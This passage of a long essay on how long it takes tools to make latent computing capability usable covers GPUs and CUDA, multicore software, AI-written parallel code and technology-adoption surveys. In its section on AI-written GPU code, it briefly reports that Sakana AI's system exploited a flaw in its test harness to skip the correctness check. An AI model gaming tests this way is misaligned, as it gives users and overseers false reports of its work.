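Ian Buck, the second author of that work, had already helped to develop Brook at Stanford. Brook was an extension of C that automatically translated general computations into graphics operations. In *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, Buck and Purcell counted more than a dozen conference papers that had used graphics chips for purposes other than graphics. Each team had more or less had to work out the translation for itself.

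In Brook, the programmer marks a list of numbers as a *stream* and writes a *kernel*, a function that the chip applies to every element of the stream. The compiler turns streams into textures and kernels into pixel programs (Stanford University, *Brook Language*). Adding up a stream takes a function with one line of arithmetic, where Steinkraus and colleagues had needed a series of separate programs. Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, tried the language on five applications. Their programs ran about as fast as hand-written graphics code and up to seven times as fast as versions that ran on the computer's main processor.

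Three years before CUDA, Brook let programmers use existing cards with much less need to disguise their calculations as graphics. They still had to divide their work to suit the limits of each card, and Brook sometimes produced code that a particular card couldn't run. Owens and colleagues knew about Brook, yet in 2007 they described graphics chips as difficult to use for anything except graphics. Either most programmers needed more support than a university project without a manufacturer behind it could provide, or the chips had limits that programmers would have faced in any language.

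CUDA came with a new chip and the manufacturer's support. NVIDIA announced it on 8 November 2006, along with the GeForce 8800 (NVIDIA, 2006). The GeForce 8800 sold for $449 or $599 (Associated Press, *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*, 2006). Registered developers could get the software immediately. NVIDIA released a public test version on 16 February 2007 (NVIDIA, 2007). The finished version, released free later that year, included ready-made routines for linear algebra and signal processing (NVIDIA, 2007).

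In *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, Nickolls, Buck (by then at NVIDIA) and colleagues (2008) use the same calculation as Göddeke to show the difference. The programmer writes an ordinary C function that updates one element of $y$, then says how many copies of it to run. These copies, called *threads*, are grouped into blocks, in this case of 256. For a list of a million numbers, the program starts 3,907 blocks, and the last 192 threads do nothing. The function has two lines, and starting it takes two more. The programmer doesn't need textures, colours or rectangles, but the program still has to copy the data to the card and back.

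CUDA also let the threads in a block share a small, fast memory and wait for one another, so they could add up their results without a new pass for each step. Brook could not have done this on older cards, because it depended on circuits that NVIDIA had since added to the chip.

ATI had announced a competing plan, Stream Computing, in September 2006, citing speedups of 16-fold for a financial simulation and 20-fold for seismic data. In *2007: ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*, Newton (2007) thought NVIDIA was ahead because it offered a C compiler while ATI was still describing what it planned to do. Newton also reported that a test site at the University of Massachusetts had cut the time needed to turn X-ray images into a 3D picture from five hours to five minutes.

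### Larger networks, 2009 to 2012

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train much larger networks, which learned patterns from images without labels. Like Steinkraus and colleagues, they kept the weights on the card. This still mattered a great deal, because multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices once took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that time was calculation, with the rest going to data transfer. They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280 with a dual-core processor running the faster of two highly tuned libraries.

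| Weights in the network (millions) | Dual-core processor, seconds per million examples | Graphics card, seconds per million examples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

The largest network took 29 minutes on the graphics card and nearly 35 hours on the processor. Raina and colleagues reported that training a four-layer network with about 100 million weights now took around a day instead of several weeks. The networks they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

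They attribute the higher speedups for large networks to the card handling large matrices more efficiently. Judging from the table, this seems to be only a small part of the explanation. From the second row to the third, the network grows 8.8-fold and the card's time 7.5-fold, so the card became slightly more efficient. The processor's time grew 31-fold. If it had grown only in proportion to the network, the processor would have needed about 26,000 seconds for the third row, and the speedup would have been 19. Something made the processor code much slower on large networks, which accounts for most of the difference between 16 and 68. In the same work, the speedups for different kinds of network and learning method were between 5 and 15.

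In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs, with a network now known as AlexNet. They had trained it for five to six days on two NVIDIA gaming cards, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. Programs were allowed five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet got all five wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks and graphics cards.

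AlexNet had about 60 million weights, fewer than the largest network of 2009, so a single card could already train networks of this size by then. Researchers took three more years to combine this capacity with a very large set of labelled photographs and better training methods.

### From demonstration to effect in about seven years

Researchers demonstrated scientific calculation in general on graphics chips in about 2003, when they ran linear algebra on them. Neural networks were shown running on the chips by 2005 at the latest. From 2007, C programmers who knew nothing about graphics could use CUDA. The tooling gap was therefore about four years for scientific calculation and two for neural networks. If Brook counts as a usable tool, the gap was only a year for scientific calculation and there was none for neural networks.

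The first clear effect was AlexNet's result in 2012, seven years after the demonstration with neural networks and five after CUDA. It was a score in a research contest, which is a weaker kind of effect than the rise in factory output in the 1920s. Common use is harder to date because the potential is hard to define. Among researchers in image recognition, it probably came within two or three years of AlexNet. AlexNet's result came before graphics cards were common and helped to make them so, whereas motors became common in factories before anyone could measure their effect on productivity.

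### Better tools or better chips

At first CUDA ran only on the GeForce 8800, so everyone who adopted it had also bought a new chip. Its adoption therefore can't show whether people use the same machines more once a missing tool appears.

The new chips removed real obstacles. Owens and colleagues list three that held back graphics chips in 2006:

- They had no whole-number arithmetic, which made them a poor choice for cryptography.
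- They couldn't write efficiently to arbitrary places in memory, which many common algorithms do constantly.
- They lacked *double precision*, the 64-bit numbers that many large scientific simulations need.

The generation of chips that came with CUDA dealt with the first two limitations, and the GTX 280 of 2008 also had double precision. The older chips had no latent capability for calculations that depended on these features, so releasing CUDA in 2003 would have made no difference to those calculations. Some tasks, such as word processing, are unlikely ever to suit a graphics chip.

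Neural networks are a better test of the tool, because they needed none of the three. The NVIDIA card of 2005 was already accurate enough to train them, but it was only 1.5 times as fast as good processor code, so little capability was going unused on that task. Most of the computing power that Raina and colleagues used came from later chips. Owens and colleagues measured 53 billion operations a second on the type of card that Steinkraus and colleagues had used, while the GTX 280 had a theoretical peak of at least 311 billion. The old pixel programs would also have run faster on newer cards. Steinkraus and colleagues expected this, and one upgrade had already doubled their speed.

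The GeForce 8800 could run both pixel programs and CUDA. If two teams had written the same neural network for it, one using pixel programs and the other CUDA, the differences in speed and development time would have shown how much CUDA helped. The speedups published at the time were a poor substitute, because they usually compared a new card with whatever CPU code was available.

In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by using carefully tuned code for both a GTX 280 graphics card and a four-core Intel processor. Across 14 calculations that suit parallel hardware, the card was 2.5 times as fast on average. Others had reported speedups of 114 for one method of simulating fluids and 40 for a common operation in signal processing, but in this comparison the speedups were 5 and 3. Sorting and a physics calculation for games ran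 faster on the processor.

These results fit what the hardware could do. The card had three to six times the processor's peak arithmetic speed and could move data four to five times as fast. A much larger speedup requires either a special circuit on the card or slow code on the processor. The highest figure, 14.9 for detecting collisions between objects, came from the card's circuit for looking up textures. Even in a program that suits the card, any part that has to run in sequence limits the speedup, a rule known as Amdahl's law.

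Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which had an interest in a low figure. However, leaving out the time taken to copy data to and from the card favoured the card. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA's Andy Keane objected that they had tested an outdated chip. He also questioned whether the tuned processor code resembled what people run in practice, according to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*. *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration* supports the lower figures, estimating that a graphics card adds about as much performance as one or two ordinary processors for moderately complex calculations that read memory in irregular patterns.

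Keane's second objection is partly convincing. Most programmers don't tune their processor code, so they may well have gained far more than a factor of 2.5 by switching to a card. But they could have achieved part of that gain by tuning their code on the machine they already had. For multiplying large matrices, the main work in training a network, Lee and colleagues found that the card was about four times as fast as four processor cores. That suggests it would be roughly eight times as fast as the two cores that Raina and colleagues used, which is not far below their results for small networks but much less than 70.

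CUDA probably mattered more for how many people could use graphics chips than for how fast the chips ran. Brook had already matched hand-written graphics code, and experts had got good results without Brook or CUDA. Too few people understood both graphics and their own subject, and CUDA greatly reduced the need for people who did. The growth in speed between 2005 and 2012 came largely from the chips.

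### AI systems that write code for graphics chips

CUDA made graphics chips much easier to program, but getting the final severalfold speedup still takes specialists. In *KernelBench* (2025), Ouyang, Guo and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. They gave models 250 machine-learning tasks and asked for correct code that ran faster than PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. Without further help, the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

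Reported speedups soon proved unreliable again. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders who ran the code found that some of it was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing software to avoid the check for correct answers.

By September 2026, AI agents had helped set two records for factoring the large numbers used in cryptography by moving a demanding program to graphics chips, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). The agents adapted existing open-source software and ran it on idle machines. Owens and colleagues had ruled out cryptography as a use for graphics chips in 2007 because the chips lacked whole-number arithmetic. By then, chips had been able to do that arithmetic for well over a decade,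 so in this case much of the agents' contribution was programming.

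## Repeated measurements of software: programs for multicore processors since 2005

In 2005, Intel and AMD began selling desktop chips with two *cores*. Each core is a complete processor, so the chip can run two sequences of instructions at once. Most existing programs had only one sequence to run, so the second core did little to speed them up.

Factory owners chose whether to buy motors, but almost every new computer came with multiple cores, so price and access can't explain why programs left them idle. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured how many cores everyday programs used in 2000, 2010 and 2019, so their studies track one unused capability over almost two decades.

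### Why chip makers turned to more cores

According to *Spending Moore's Dividend*, the speed of a single processor grew by 40 to 50% a year for about 30 years. Programmers didn't have to do anything to benefit, because old programs ran faster on new chips.

Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, warned that the rapid rise in chip speeds had ended. Intel's chips had reached 2 gigahertz (2 billion cycles a second) in August 2001, and on the earlier trend they would have reached 10 gigahertz by early 2005. But they ran at only about 3.4 gigahertz, and Intel had just cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip. Faster chips used too much power, leaked too much current and produced too much heat to remove easily. But manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip every two years, and they used the extra ones to add cores.

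To use several cores, a program has to divide its work into *threads*, sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. A program with one thread can use at most a hundredth of a 100-core chip. Programmers had known how to write threads since the 1960s, but few had needed to. Several companies had sold parallel computers and failed, because customers could wait for a faster ordinary processor. Sutter called concurrency, or writing programs that do several things at once, the next major revolution in how people write software. Sutter argued that such revolutions grow out of technologies that programmers have refined for years, because a new technology generally takes at least seven years to become solid enough for broad use.

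Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a laboratory to work on the problem. They had given up on software that would turn ordinary programs into parallel ones automatically. Instead, they planned for a few experts to write fast parallel building blocks, which other programmers could assemble without dealing with threads. They chose five demanding applications to guide the work, including a web browser and a speech recogniser.

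### Two threads and one number

Jackson and Ylvisaker, in *Multithreading in Desktop Applications*, give a small example of what makes threads difficult. Two threads each add 1 to the same number in memory. To do so, a thread reads the number, adds 1 and writes the result back. If the number starts at 5, the steps can fall in this order:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Number in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
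| 1 | reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | writes 6 | | 6 |
| 4 | | writes 6 | 6 |

The answer should be 7, but one of the additions has disappeared. Programmers call this a *race*. It depends on timing that differs from run to run, so a program can pass many tests and still contain one. Sutter had come across many teams whose programs ran perfectly for many customers until one installed a machine with more than one processor. Threads on a single processor take turns, and the error occurs only if a turn ends between the reading and the writing, but it is more likely on two processors because the threads run at the same time.

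The usual remedy is a *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time. A thread has to take the lock before it changes the number, and any other thread that needs the lock has to wait (*General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) describes this arrangement for a shared counter). But if thread A holds one lock and needs a second, while thread B holds the second and needs the first, both wait forever. A program can also be safe but no faster than before, because its threads spend their time waiting for the same lock.

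Jackson and Ylvisaker even proposed that the operating system should stop a program's short tasks from overlapping. They argued that most desktop computers have cores to spare, so the system could leave some idle to avoid errors.

### Amdahl's law

Work that has to wait its turn limits how much any number of cores can help. Suppose a program takes one unit of time on one core, and a share $p$ of its work can be divided evenly among cores. The rest, $1-p$, has to run in sequence. On $n$ cores the divisible part takes $p/n$, so the total time is

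$$T(n) = (1-p) + \frac{p}{n}$$

and the program is faster by a factor of

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a program whose work is 90% parallel runs 4.7 times as fast on 8 cores as on one, and 8.8 times as fast on 64. It can never run more than 10 times as fast, because extra cores don't shorten the sequential tenth. If only 40% of the work is parallel, the limit is 1.7 times. Real programs speed up less than the formula predicts, because it leaves out the time threads spend coordinating and assumes they share the work equally.

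The law applies to a problem of fixed size. For example, if a program takes 10 seconds to start up and 90 seconds to process a video, and only the processing can be split among cores, the program can run at most 10 times as fast. With a video twice as long, the processing takes 180 seconds and the limit rises to 19 times. Larger tasks can therefore make good use of cores that would be wasted on small ones.

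### How many cores programs kept busy

A desktop computer spends much of its time waiting for its user. The Michigan researchers therefore needed a measure that ignores idle time, and they defined *thread-level parallelism* as the average number of threads running whenever at least one is running:

$$\text{TLP} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,c_i}{1 - c_0}$$

Here $c_i$ is the share of time in which exactly $i$ threads run, so $c_0$ is the idle share, and $n$ is the most threads the machine can run at once. Suppose a computer is idle 40% of the time and runs one thread for 30%, two for 20% and four for 10%. The sum is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 1.83.

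*Automatic Monitoring for Interactive Performance and Power Reduction* (Flautner, 2001) describes the first study, from 2000, before desktop chips had more than one core. The study covered 52 workloads under three operating systems (Windows NT, Linux and BeOS), mostly on a computer with four separate processors. Most workloads scored below 1.5. Under Windows, Microsoft Word scored 1.11 and the game Quake 2 scored 1.02. A video player that its programmers had divided into threads by hand scored 3.76.

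*Thread-level parallelism and interactive performance of desktop applications* (Flautner, 2000) found that a second processor cut the response time to mouse clicks by 22% on average, out of a possible 50%. But single processors were then doubling in speed every 18 months. Flautner calculated that even for the more parallel programs, a machine with two processors was only about nine months ahead of a machine with one processor of the same speed. Rewriting a program for two processors was therefore hardly worth the trouble in 2000.

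Ten years later, Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues (2010) repeated the study in *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, using an Apple computer with eight cores, each able to run two threads. They tested programs under Windows 7 and OS X. A person ran every test by hand at least five times, following a strict script.

| Type of program | Average thread-level parallelism, 2010 |
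|---|---|
| Office | 1.2 |
| Music and video playback | 1.5 |
| Games | 1.6 |
| Web browsing | 2.0 |
| Image editing and 3D modelling | 2.1 |
| Video editing and conversion | 7.4 |

Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were more than enough for most desktop programs. The programs had plenty of threads. Adobe Reader, for example, created 239 during its test and had 24 at a time on average, yet it scored only 1.2 to 1.3. Programmers seem to have used threads mainly to keep their code organised, for example by separating the user interface from the work behind it. Office programs had improved since 2000 largely because a virus scanner could now run on another core.

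By the third study the average had risen to 3.1. In *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications*, Feng, Pal and colleagues (2019) found that most programs at some moment reached 12 threads, the maximum in their tests. They concluded that software had become better at using the hardware but could still improve. Their sample included newer kinds of work, such as cryptocurrency mining, so some of the rise may come from new programs that suit many cores rather than from better versions of the old ones.

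### Missing tools or unsuitable tasks

A low score can mean that programmers haven't divided the work among cores or that the work can't be divided. In the 2010 test of Adobe Reader under Windows, one thread ran for 25% of the time, two for 8% and three for 1%, and the computer was otherwise idle. Even if unlimited cores had reduced the periods with two or three threads to nothing, the busy time would only have fallen from 34% to 25%. By Amdahl's reasoning, more cores could have made Adobe Reader at most 1.4 times as fast.

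However, this limit applies to the program as written. Someone might still find a way to split the parts that ran on one thread across several threads. The best evidence on whether this can be done comes from different programs that do the same job.

Three comparisons show programs using less parallelism than their tasks allowed. In the 2000 study, Microsoft's Visual C++ scored 1.18 when compiling a single project because it handled the files one at a time. GNU make, which can compile several files at once, scored 3.27 on the same four-processor machine, though with different source code. In 2010, the game Call of Duty 4 scored 2.1 under Windows, but its OS X version scored 1.2 on the same computer. The web browser on BeOS drew the objects on a page in parallel and scored higher than browsers on Windows NT, even though the BeOS machine used only two processors.

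The tools to do better existed, since someone had used them, but old programs still had to be redesigned. The owner of a program that runs well enough is in a similar position to the owner of a working steam factory. This delay seems to come more from the need to reorganise than from a lack of tools. But the tools also made the redesign expensive, because threads and locks are so easy to get wrong.

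Some programs didn't need more speed. Word left the fast computer idle for 74% of the 2010 test, so its users would hardly have noticed an improvement. Blake and colleagues checked this by repeating the tests on a small computer with an Intel Atom chip, whose cores were about 30% as fast. Word's idle time fell to 35%, and the tester found the office programs sluggish. Yet Word's score rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 on a chip that could run four threads, so people were now waiting for the computer while most of its capacity went unused. Blake and colleagues blame the software, which is probably right for games and browsers. But the study had no parallel version of Word to compare, so it isn't clear how much of Word's work could be divided.

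Video conversion came closest to using the whole machine. The program HandBrake converted 12.5 frames a second on two cores, 26 on four and 53 on eight. When each core could run two threads, it reached 75 frames a second but kept only eight or nine of the 16 available threads busy. According to its developers' notes, the encoding method itself had bottlenecks beyond that point.

### Where programs used the cores early

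Web servers could use more cores almost immediately, so their tooling gap was close to zero. Each visitor's request is largely independent of the others, so a programmer can write ordinary sequential code for one request and the server can run many copies of it. Servers had been running this way long before 2004, and *Spending Moore's Dividend* calls them the main commercial success of parallel computing.

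Google built a tool called MapReduce to process large collections of data. To count the words in a million documents, a programmer writes one function that counts the words in a single document and another that adds up the counts. MapReduce distributes the documents across many computers, runs the functions and combines the results. Google's engineers solved the problems of parallel programming so that MapReduce's users didn't have to. Berkeley's researchers hoped to do something similar for desktop software.

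Scientists took up parallel machines because no other hardware was nearly as fast. Their tools, chiefly OpenMP for the cores of one machine and MPI for groups of machines, were hard to use and made mistakes easy, but skilled people were willing to spend the effort. Game programmers later did the same. Their experience is closer to that of the researchers who wrote pixel programs before CUDA than to that of web programmers.

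Desktop work can also move to servers, where many users share the cores. A company that runs a program on its own servers for thousands of users can keep the cores busy by running many sequential copies at once. If the number of cores per chip doubles, the company needs half as many computers for the same work, though no individual user gets a faster answer.

For ordinary desktop programs, the date of common use depends on what counts as potential use. In 2019, 14 years after the first dual-core desktop chips, these programs used an average of 3.1 threads. That was only about a quarter of their potential, if that means all 12 threads. But if programmers could realistically make at most 90% of the work parallel, the potential was 5.7 by Amdahl's law, and 3.1 was more than half of it. Progress may also not last as chips gain cores. *Spending Moore's Dividend* cites the computer scientist Kathy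 Yelick, who has said that programmers must redesign and rewrite their parallel code with each tenfold increase in parallelism.

### How much speed ordinary code leaves unused

Idle cores are only part of the speed that programs fail to use. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, illustrated this with the multiplication of two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Their fastest version ran more than 60,000 times as fast as a simple program in the popular language Python. One of them, Tao Schardl, used the same example in a lecture at MIT. These are the timings for the first steps in Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*:

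| Version | Seconds | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C, with the loops in a better order | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with the compiler's optimisations switched on | 55 | 385 |

All of these versions do the same arithmetic, and none of them has parallel loops yet. Reordering the loops helps because the program then reads numbers that are adjacent in memory. The last version is 385 times as fast as the first but still reaches only 0.3% of the machine's theoretical peak. The remaining factor of more than 300 has to come from using all the cores, using instructions that handle several numbers at once, and making better use of the chip's fast memory.

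Much of this waste is deliberate. C and optimising compilers were decades old by 2020, and programmers who choose Python do so to save their own time. *Spending Moore's Dividend* makes the same point about earlier software. In one of its experiments, showing a short message in a pop-up window took about 21 times as much computation as printing it as plain text. Users preferred the window, and faster chips made the extra computation practical.

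Matrix multiplication is also an unusually favourable case. Its billions of multiplications hardly depend on one another, and most people who need it call a finished library that experts have already tuned. The factor of 60,000 is how much speed a simple program can waste on a task that suits the hardware very well, and a word processor would not gain nearly as much.

### Parallel code written by AI

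If parallel programs are scarce mainly because they take skilled people a long time to write, AI models that can write them would remove much of the obstacle, but early results were discouraging. *P4OMP* (2025) lists invented syntax, missing required instructions and races as typical faults in OpenMP code from models that had no reference material. *CodegenBench* (2026) cites a test in which fewer than 70% of OpenMP programs passed even after several attempts, and the pass rate for MPI programs was lower.

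*From Prompts to Performance* (2026) tested how well models could write a parallel program from a single prompt. They did well with OpenMP, which is widely used, but poorly with HPX, a less common C++ library. One recurring error was an outdated function name. Minor corrections fixed a substantial share of the failures, and larger corrections brought nearly all combinations of model and problem close to 100%.

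An agent that compiles and tests its own code can make many such corrections itself. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) tested agents on OpenMP, HPX and two other systems for dividing work into tasks. Capable models produced correct code in 63 to 86% of configurations without human help, and HPX was now among the systems they handled most reliably. Models that did not compile and test their code almost never succeeded. Success depended more on how familiar the library was than on how hard the algorithm was, which suggests that the models struggled mainly with the tools rather than with parallel reasoning.

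Several of the correct programs, however, contained no parallelism, and others divided the work into pieces of an unsuitable size or made the tasks run one after another. The best matched a tuned library for matrix calculations, but many gained little from extra cores. The agents missed these faults because they checked whether the answer was right and rarely measured how the speed changed with the number of cores. They could probably catch many of them if their instructions or scaffold required a simple test, such as timing each program on one, two, four and eight cores. Races would be harder to catch, because a program with a race can still give the right answer in every test.

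## Surveys of many technologies: how long adoption has usually taken

Factory motors, graphics chips and multicore processors are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Economists have collected figures on dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster.

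That figure is an adoption lag, so we can learn little from it about how long people waited for a usable tool. It also leaves out inventions that failed.

### Working out a date from a curve

Few countries recorded when someone first used a steamship or a telephone. More of them recorded how many tons of shipping or how many telephones they had, often starting years later. Comin and Hobijn work backwards from these figures. In their model, a technology arrives as a series of improved versions. Just after a country adopts it, each new version adds a lot to the range available, so use grows fast. Later versions add proportionally less, and growth slows. The version they published as a working paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives the equation as

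$$m = \beta_1 + y + \beta_2 t + \beta_3\left[(\mu-1)\ln(t-T) - (1-\alpha)(y-l)\right] + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$, $y$ and $y-l$ are the logarithms of the amount of the technology used, national income and income per person. The year is $t$, the year of adoption is $T$, and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The term $\beta_1$ moves a country's whole curve up or down, and only $T$ changes how sharply the curve bends, so a country doesn't count as a late adopter just because it uses little of a technology.

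The slope of $\ln(t-T)$ is $1/(t-T)$. Suppose one country adopted a technology in 1900 and another in 1940. In 1950 the slopes are 0.02 and 0.10. By 1960 they are 0.017 and 0.05, so growth has slowed much more in the country that started late.

The working paper dates steam and motor ships from a 1788 patent. This method puts their adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan had a larger fleet than Argentina, but its curve was steeper, so the method dates its adoption later. The equation fits Japan badly because it can't account for the destruction of the Japanese merchant fleet in the Second World War.

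Comin and Hobijn estimated $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ from American data and applied them to every country. They got usable estimates for about two thirds of the combinations of country and technology. Most of the other estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, often because the data were noisy or started too late. The average lag in the working paper was 47 years, but a few very long lags raise it a lot. The median was 35 years and the standard deviation was 39.

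### Arriving in a country and being widely used there

A technology can reach a country but remain rare there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries and how intensively they were then used. The average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years, and it had fallen faster in poorer countries than in Western ones. But once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it only 47% as intensively as Western countries did, and this gap was wider for newer technologies.

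Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe another measure, the *usage lag*. It is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as little as a given country does now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years, even though Uruguayans had had electricity for decades.

Intensity also makes common use harder to date. The share of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest when half of the eventual adopters have joined, but the amount used often doesn't follow such a curve. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 combinations of country and technology in which the S-curve fitted the amount used badly in 53% of cases. In more than half of these, the ceiling kept rising, so the level that counts as half of potential use rose too.

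### The newest technologies

In 2026 Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. These are some of their estimates:

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag (years) | Range without the lowest and highest tenth |
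|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First commercial power station, 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Solar power | Silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Mobile phones | First call from a portable phone, 1973 | 14 | 11 to 19 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Wind power | First reliable large turbine, 1978 | 23 | 13 to 33 |
| Internet | Its common protocol, 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
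| 2G mobile networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| 3G mobile networks | Launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 | 2 to 10 |
| 4G mobile networks | Launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

Digital technologies have clearly spread faster than older ones, while solar power and electric cars have not. But the exact figures for the newest technologies are weak. Fink and colleagues kept estimated adoption dates that fell up to ten years before a technology's invention, so some countries appear to have had 4G before it existed. A ten-year error matters little for steamships, but it is five times the average lag for 4G. For 2G, there were usable estimates for only 23 of 110 countries.

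The length of the lag also depends on the event it is counted from. Electric cars were on American roads around 1900, so counting from then would give a lag of more than a century. The lags for 2G, 3G and 4G are counted from when a company launched a service to the public, while the lag for solar power is counted from an event in a laboratory, which explains some of the difference between 2 years and 56.

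Fink and colleagues also find that poorer countries have caught up in how intensively they use 3G and 4G. But they measure this by how many people live within reach of a signal, which doesn't show how many have a phone or what they do with it. They measure internet use by the number of users, and on that measure developing countries were still at about 44% of the level of advanced economies.

It is unclear how much further adoption lags can fall. Comin and Hobijn found in their working paper that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and noted that this could not go on forever. If the trend had continued from the internet's 6-year lag, the lag would have reached zero for technologies invented around 1997, but 3G came after that and still took 7 years.

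### Why these are not tooling gaps

A tooling gap is a period when only specialists can use a capability. During most of the years in these averages, though, ordinary people in some countries were already using the technology. Edison's power station began selling electricity to customers in 1882, so the average lag of 49 years was mostly the time other countries took to follow. The averages also weight every country equally, whatever its population, so they don't show how long a typical person or the first users waited.

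Once a working tool exists in one country, delays elsewhere usually have a cause other than the lack of a tool. An early version of this research, Comin and Hobijn (2006), found that where lags mattered, low education and a lack of openness to trade largely determined them. Japan adopted steamships much later than other countries that are now rich, but after its change of government in 1867 it industrialised and adopted the other technologies of the 19th century about as early as they did. Policy can affect how quickly even the same seeds spread. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton cropland in the United States and five in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approval process was simpler.

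There are exceptions, because a tool that works in one place may not work in another. Breeders have to adapt genetically modified crops to local soil, climate and pests, so farmers in one country can still lack a usable version after farmers elsewhere have one.

Some adoption lags include a tooling gap. The first call from a portable phone was in 1973, but handheld phones went on sale only about ten years later. Those ten years make up most of the average lag of 14 years. Engineering explains only part of that delay, because American regulators also took years to allot the radio frequencies. The 4G figure includes no tooling gap, because it is measured from when the service was ready for customers.

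The earliest country's lag is a better guide, as an upper limit on the tooling gap, because a country can't normally use a technology in quantity until a usable version exists. The American lag for steamships was 25 years, so the tooling gap was probably no longer than that and may have been much shorter.

### Technologies whose tools never came

These averages can't include inventions that nobody adopted, because those have no usage curve. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a dataset of 104, keeping major ones with figures for both rich and poor countries. They then assumed that these were representative of everything invented in the period. That is a reasonable way to study why incomes differ, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often promising inventions are never adopted.

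The averages can also leave out slow countries. Comin and Hobijn's working paper used data up to 2003 and required more than ten years of figures, so a country was included in the internet's average only if its records began by 1993, ten years after the paper's starting date for the internet. Leaving out countries that took longer makes adoption of the newest technologies look faster than it was.

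Itanium, a processor that Intel developed with Hewlett-Packard and released in 2001, is a well-known example of a missing tool in computing. As a program runs, most fast processors work out which instructions they can execute at the same time. Itanium left most of this to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The compiler had to do it in advance, without knowing how long data would take to arrive from memory or which way the program would branch. In *An Interview with Donald Knuth* (2008), the computer scientist said that the hoped-for compilers had turned out to be "basically impossible to write". Itanium did better on scientific programs, whose steps are easier to predict. Compilers were not its only problem, since it also faced cheaper rivals that ran existing software well. Intel stopped shipping it in 2021.

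Nobody managed to make Itanium run ordinary programs fast. It had a latent capability to do so only if such compilers were possible, and people waiting for better compilers in 2003 couldn't tell whether they were impossible or only very difficult. In the same interview, Knuth suspected that writing programs for multicore chips might prove a worse flop than Itanium. This was too pessimistic, since desktop programs used about three threads on average by 2019.

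The Cell processor, which Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed for the PlayStation 3, a 2006 game console, was hard to program. It combined one ordinary core with eight simpler ones, each with only 256 kilobytes of its own memory. Programmers had to divide up the work and move data in and out of these small memories themselves. Experts managed this, and in 2008 a supercomputer built with a version of Cell became the first to sustain a quadrillion calculations a second. But most programmers never got tools that made this easy, and Sony chose a conventional processor for its next console in 2013.

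A hypothetical example shows how much such cases matter. Suppose inventors demonstrate six technologies in 1980. Four get usable tools after 3, 6, 10 and 21 years, and the other two still have none in 2020.

| | Only the four with tools | All six |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 10 years | At least 20 years |
| Median gap | 8 years | 15.5 years |
| Share with a tool within 10 years | 75% | 50% |

Leaving out the two failures halves the average wait, even if each counts as only 40 years. If their tools never come, the true average is infinite, so the median and the share of capabilities with a tool by a given date are more useful.

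Collections of cases can also overstate the usual delay. Historians write about electric motors because the delay was long and puzzling, and they rarely write about tools that arrived on time.

### A base rate for forecasters

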